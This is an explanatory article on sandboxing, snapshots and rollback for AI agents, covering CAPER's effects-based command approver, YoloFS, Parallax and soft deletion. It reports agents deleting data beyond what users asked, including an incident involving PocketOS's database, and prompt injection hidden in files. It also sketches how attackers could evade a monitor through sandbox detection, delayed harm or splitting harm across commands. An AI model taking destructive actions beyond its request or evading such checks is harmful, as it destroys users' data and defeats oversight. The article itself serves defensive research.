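Running a command provisionally is most useful when its text doesn't determine its effect. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, which deletes whatever the project's Makefile specifies. It may remove only build files, or the source code as well.

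### One file deletion, start to finish

Suppose an employee asks an agent on a company's file server to free up disk space. The agent finds an old script, `cleanup.sh`, and proposes to run it.

1. **Snapshot.** The harness saves the state of the workspace. The snapshot can share unchanged files with the live copy, so it takes little time or space.
2. **Run.** The script runs without network access. It deletes 340 temporary files and a folder of 9,000 scanned invoices. The harness doesn't yet show the agent any output.
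3. **List of changes.** The harness compares the workspace with the snapshot and lists both deletions.
4. **Decision.** A rule, a person or a model compares the list with the request. The employee asked for disk space, which doesn't obviously include deleting the invoices, so the reviewer refuses.
5. **Commit or roll back.** The harness restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. The agent can then propose deleting only the temporary files. If the reviewer had approved, the harness would have kept the new state and discarded the snapshot.

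The invoices are gone between steps 2 and 5, but the deletion hasn't passed its commit point, because the harness can still reverse it without anyone's help.

The same method wouldn't work for `old-exports`. That volume is on the cloud provider's systems, so a snapshot of the agent's workspace doesn't include it. Only the provider could make that deletion provisional.

### Transactions, sagas and the output commit problem

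Database engineers have dealt with half-finished and unwanted changes for decades. Their basic tool is the transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If a bank moves €100 between two accounts and its computer fails after subtracting the money from the first, the database puts the €100 back.

Many databases use a write-ahead log to support commit and rollback. Before changing an account, the database records the change, such as "account A, from 500 to 400", in permanent storage. After a crash, it repeats the changes from transactions that had committed and reverses the rest. An agent's audit log may record only that a balance changed, which isn't enough to restore the old balance.

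A transaction often makes other users wait for the records it is using, so it suits tasks that take milliseconds better than tasks that take hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an alternative for long tasks in *Sagas* (1987). A saga is a series of steps T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which commits separately and has a compensating step C. If the task fails after step j, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

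T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

For example, a travel agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car, so it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The customer may still owe a cancellation fee, and another traveller may not have booked a seat because the flight looked full. Before allowing a call, the POLAR gate searches for a similar sequence of compensating steps.

Distributed systems, in which several computers work together, also face the output commit problem. Suppose a program orders chairs from a supplier, crashes and restarts from a snapshot taken before the order. The supplier still has an order that the program has no record of placing. Engineers therefore make the system hold each message to the outside world until it is certain that the system will never have to roll back to a point before the message was sent.

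An agent's harness can hold an email until a reviewer has approved the work that led to it. This works if the agent can carry on without a reply. If the agent needs an answer from an outside service before its next step, the harness has to send the request before review or stop the task.

### GoEX: run first, check afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for applying these ideas to language-model agents in *GoEX*. They proposed "post-facto" validation, in which a user checks an action's effects after it has run and reverses any that are unwanted. GoEX combines an undo function with damage confinement, which limits the harm an action can do. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package repository, it undoes effects by creating reverse calls.

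A reverse call might delete a chat message, but people could already have read it. GoEX makes repair easier, but the user still checks the action only after it has taken effect, and has to finish checking within the review window.

YoloFS, the file system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, holds an agent's file changes in a staging area and shows the agent a summary after each command. A person then reviews the accumulated changes before they reach the real files.

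### What CAPER's approver receives

CAPER, a system by Wu and colleagues (October 2026), has a model judge the effects of each command before committing them. It covers only shell commands, which an agent types as text to run programs. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, here, no network access. CAPER takes a snapshot before each command and records the command's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a connection.

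A typical raw recording is 62.5 kilobytes long and mostly irrelevant. CAPER reduces it to an effects report with a median length of 0.9 kilobytes, which covers:

- **File changes.** For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
- **Connection attempts.** It gives the destination and any relevant files that the same process had already read.
- **Reads of protected files.** These include files of passwords, even if the command does nothing further with them.
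- **Printed output.** If this appears to contain a credential, the report gives the type but not the value.
- **Gaps.** The report states what it leaves out and whether the command finished.

The approver is a separate model that receives this report, the user's task, the command and the session's history, including shortened tool results. It is instructed to treat all of this as evidence and not to follow any instructions it finds there. If it allows the command, CAPER keeps the state the command has already produced, so the command doesn't have to run again. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

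In one test, the agent ran a project's dependency-checking script, `check-deps.py`. Nothing in the command looked suspicious. The effects report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to connect to outside addresses, and the approver blocked it. The connections had already failed because the container had no network.

### How CAPER compared with other approvers

Wu and colleagues used two sets of tasks. One of them, SABER, has 682 shell-only tasks in which an ordinary development request could lead to harm, such as a leaked password or lost data. Depending on the task, the harm could come from hostile instructions hidden in a file, a mistake by the agent, or a request that is itself dangerous given the state of the project.

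The second set, YoloFS-Ext, is built from 13 small projects. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a judge that blocks the twin has made a mistake.

The table shows the share of tasks that ended in harm and the share of safe twins that were blocked. CARE applies rules to the text of a command and refers unclear cases to a model. The three guardrail models are classifiers that look for unsafe requests or actions.

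| System | SABER tasks harmed | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Three guardrail models | 16.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same judging model, GPT-5.6 Luna. CAPER cut harm on YoloFS-Ext from 62.7% to 6.9%. (The auto mode figures may differ from what customers get, since Wu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's own judging model.)

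In the standard setup, CAPER blocked the harmful command in 86 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and eight tasks ended in harm. The agent presumably never ran the command in the remaining eight. If so, the approver missed about 8.5% of the harmful commands it judged.

YoloFS depended on the agent to notice the damage in the summary and undo it. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. The test left out the person who is supposed to review the changes before they reach the real files, so it doesn't measure how well YoloFS would work as designed.

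### What observation adds

Wu and colleagues also varied what CAPER's approver received on YoloFS-Ext. In every row below, it had the command and the session's history.

| Additional information | Dangerous tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The prediction prevented at least as much harm as observation did, but an approver relying on it still blocked most of the safe twins, including every one whose tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read. Observation therefore helped mainly by letting the approver allow harmless commands with confidence.

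The approver did even better when it saw only the command and its observed effects, without the session's history. Harm occurred in 1.0% of dangerous tasks, and the approver blocked no safe twins. The history may have led it to treat the user's request to run the tool as consent to everything the tool did. However, an approver that can't see the request can't tell a deletion the user wanted from one they didn't. YoloFS-Ext doesn't test for this weakness, because it has no tasks where the user wanted the destructive change.

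The results also depend on the quality of the approver. When the approver was a weaker model, showing it the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

### How far to trust CAPER's results

YoloFS-Ext favours CAPER, because the harm is always a deleted or overwritten file that appears in a short list of changes. On SABER, CAPER did best on code tampering and on harm involving leaks or outside connections. It did no better than auto mode on data destruction tasks, where harm occurred in 14.3% of tasks with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of about one task. For an operator mainly concerned about irreversible deletion, that result is less encouraging than the overall 6.7%.

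The 1.0% false-block rate may not apply to ordinary work either. On SABER, CAPER blocked 23.7% of all commands and at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. Many of those blocks were presumably correct, since the tasks contain dangers, but we can't tell how many because SABER has no safe twins. The agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with CAPER and 57.4% with no approval.

Wu and colleagues ran each task once. They also corrected SABER's scoring rules themselves after finding false positives. Under the original rules, CAPER's harm rate was 9.0%, still the lowest of the systems tested. They didn't test CAPER against attackers who know how it works. Such an attacker could write a program that does no harm when it detects the sandbox, delays the harm, or spreads it over several commands.

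CAPER takes little time or money to run. Approval typically took 3.2 seconds per command. The sandbox added about half a second when the approver allowed the command and 1.5 seconds when it blocked it. Model costs rose from $0.006 per SABER task without approval to $0.019 with CAPER, but most of the increase pays for the approver, which would cost almost as much without the effects report.

### Parallax: saving a copy before destructive actions

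*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that checks an action, runs it for real and keeps a way to reverse it. The agent's model runs in a process that can't execute anything, and a separate process checks and performs the actions the model proposes. Before that second process overwrites or deletes a file, or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle saves the affected item's contents and metadata where the agent can't access them. The user can later order a rollback.

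Chronicle has to identify in advance what an action will destroy. This is easy when the agent tries to delete a named file, but harder when it runs a script like `cleanup.sh`. CAPER avoids the problem by taking a snapshot of the whole container before every command.

By default, Chronicle keeps copies for 30 days, up to a maximum of 100 copies. If it discards the oldest copy when it reaches the limit, and an agent deletes 20 files a minute, the first copy would be gone after five minutes. The review window would then be five minutes instead of 30 days.

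Fokou claims reversibility only for what the system itself controls. Emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services may be irreversible, and Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. Parallax's checks before execution blocked 98.9% of 280 test attacks with no false positives, but this result doesn't measure how often Chronicle's rollback succeeds.

### How rare rollback is in published research

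Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works, mostly about agents that keep memories or other records between tasks. Only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Those 27 cover three different operations:

- **Internal-state rollback** restores something the agent has stored, such as a fact in its memory.
- **Workflow rollback** compensates for the completed steps of an unfinished task, as a saga does.
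- **External-effect rollback** reverses something that has already happened outside, such as a payment or a deletion.

Ding and colleagues say that external-effect rollback is rarer than the total of 27 suggests, but they didn't count the three kinds separately. The total is also uncertain. When a second person independently classified 236 of the works, at least one of the two classifiers found rollback in 19, but both found it in only 11. Even a large error wouldn't close the gap between 27 and 269. However, the choice of works may also matter, because the survey focused on persistent memory rather than agent safety in general.

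Rollback is becoming more common. None of the works from before 2025 offered it, while 9.5% of those from 2026 do. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often an agent recovered after its stored information was corrupted, or what resources recovery required.

### Delay as a simple form of provisional execution

A service can get some of the same benefit without a sandbox by waiting before it makes a change permanent. With soft deletion, the service removes data from normal use but keeps it for a fixed period. Holding a message or scheduling a payment also leaves time to cancel it.

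Railway added such a delay to its API shortly after an agent deleted PocketOS's database. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. The delay doesn't help a customer who runs a database command that deletes the tables inside a volume.

Soft deletion works particularly well when the missing data causes an obvious fault. PocketOS's founder noticed the loss within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him plenty of time to reverse it. But nothing would break if an agent deleted `old-exports`, because no server was using it. In the earlier example, the engineer requested recovery 67 hours after the deletion, so a 48-hour period would have ended 19 hours too soon.

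The delay also fails if the agent can skip it. Roboflow, a service for building computer-vision models, keeps deleted projects in a trash folder for 30 days (*Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*). A user can restore them or empty the trash immediately, so an agent with permission to empty the trash could permanently delete a project in two calls instead of one. Deleting a project also cancels any training job in progress, and restoring the project may not recover the lost training time.

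Delaying permanent deletion takes up storage. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous Railway customer complains that a deleted volume still counted towards their storage limit during the 48-hour grace period and stopped them from setting up a replacement. Storage needs grow with the retention period. If an organisation's agents delete 50 gigabytes a day and it keeps the deleted data for 30 days, it needs 1,500 gigabytes to hold it.

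Holding messages slows communication. If a harness holds each reply to a customer for ten minutes, a conversation with six replies takes at least an hour. A short hold may still be worthwhile for bulk email, where one mistake reaches thousands of people and few of them need the message immediately.

### Payments, disclosures and physical acts

Provisional execution works only for effects that the operator can contain or that an outside service can hold. For example, a hotel can ask a card company to reserve a deposit and later collect or release it. An agent could reserve the deposit and leave a person to approve collecting it. If an agent completes a bank transfer instead, the operator may have to ask the recipient to return the money.

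A disclosure cannot be rolled back once someone has read it. CAPER can detect an attempted leak before it happens only because the container has no network access. An operator who turns the network on for a task that needs it loses this protection for anything the agent sends. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing trusted services such as package registries, which supply software components, because anything downloaded stays in the container and can still be discarded. But the download request still leaves the container, and its address can contain data.

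The same limit applies to commercial sandboxes. Railway announced in *Changelog #0308* (2026) that customers on every plan could run agents in disposable virtual machines, save checkpoints and make copies to try several approaches in parallel. Customers can also connect these machines to their private network to use existing databases. If an agent changes a live database through that connection, destroying the virtual machine doesn't undo the change.

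Physical actions can't be rolled back from a snapshot either. If an agent has a laboratory robot mix two chemicals, restoring a saved state won't separate them. The operator could run a simulation first, but that would only predict the effects, and the prediction might be wrong.

### Changes made by other people

A rollback can also erase work that someone else has done since the snapshot, as Waghmare and Sufi found with files, Git and databases. The risk is small for CAPER because it normally decides within seconds and the agent has the container to itself. The risk grows when a snapshot covers a shared system or the decision takes hours.

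Railway's *Changelog #0307* (2026) describes a way to undo upgrades to Postgres, a widely used database program. Railway makes a backup before the upgrade, and the customer can return to it for a limited time. Doing so discards everything written to the database after the upgrade. If a shop upgrades at noon, takes 200 orders, and goes back to the old version at 17:00, it loses those orders unless it has another record of them.

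A safer method is to restore the old version as a separate database. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a feature that restores a Postgres database to an earlier time as a new service and leaves the current database unchanged. The shop could then copy the missing data across without losing recent orders. Someone still has to decide what to do when both versions contain changes to the same record, and the shop has to pay for two databases in the meantime.

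### Agents that repeat an action after a restore

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new harm if the agent loses its record of what it has already done, which is a form of the output commit problem. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice at 10:00 and the harness then restores the agent to a checkpoint from 9:55. The agent's records now show the invoice as unpaid, so it pays again.

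Ding and colleagues describe work showing that restored agents can duplicate irreversible effects in this way. A restore can also make a used permission valid again. If the harness stored a manager's approval of one payment in the checkpoint, the agent would appear to have permission for the second payment too.

The solution is to keep records of outside actions and used approvals separately from the checkpoint. When the restored agent tries to pay the invoice again, the harness finds the earlier payment and returns its recorded result without sending another request. A payment service can add a second safeguard if each request carries a unique identifier and the service ignores repeats. The identifier has to stay the same after the restore, or the service will treat the second request as a new payment.

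After a rollback, an agent that forgets why its last attempt failed may repeat the mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the environment and the agent's recent history but keeps a separate memory of what the agent learned. For example, the agent can remember that a route was blocked, but it has to check again whether it still has an item it picked up after the checkpoint. The agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer model decides whether one is needed.

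This method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives Yu and colleagues tested. Their benchmarks measure whether agents finish long tasks, so the improvement doesn't show that the method prevents harm. A memory written by a language model also wouldn't be reliable enough to prevent duplicate payments, because that requires an exact record the agent can't alter.
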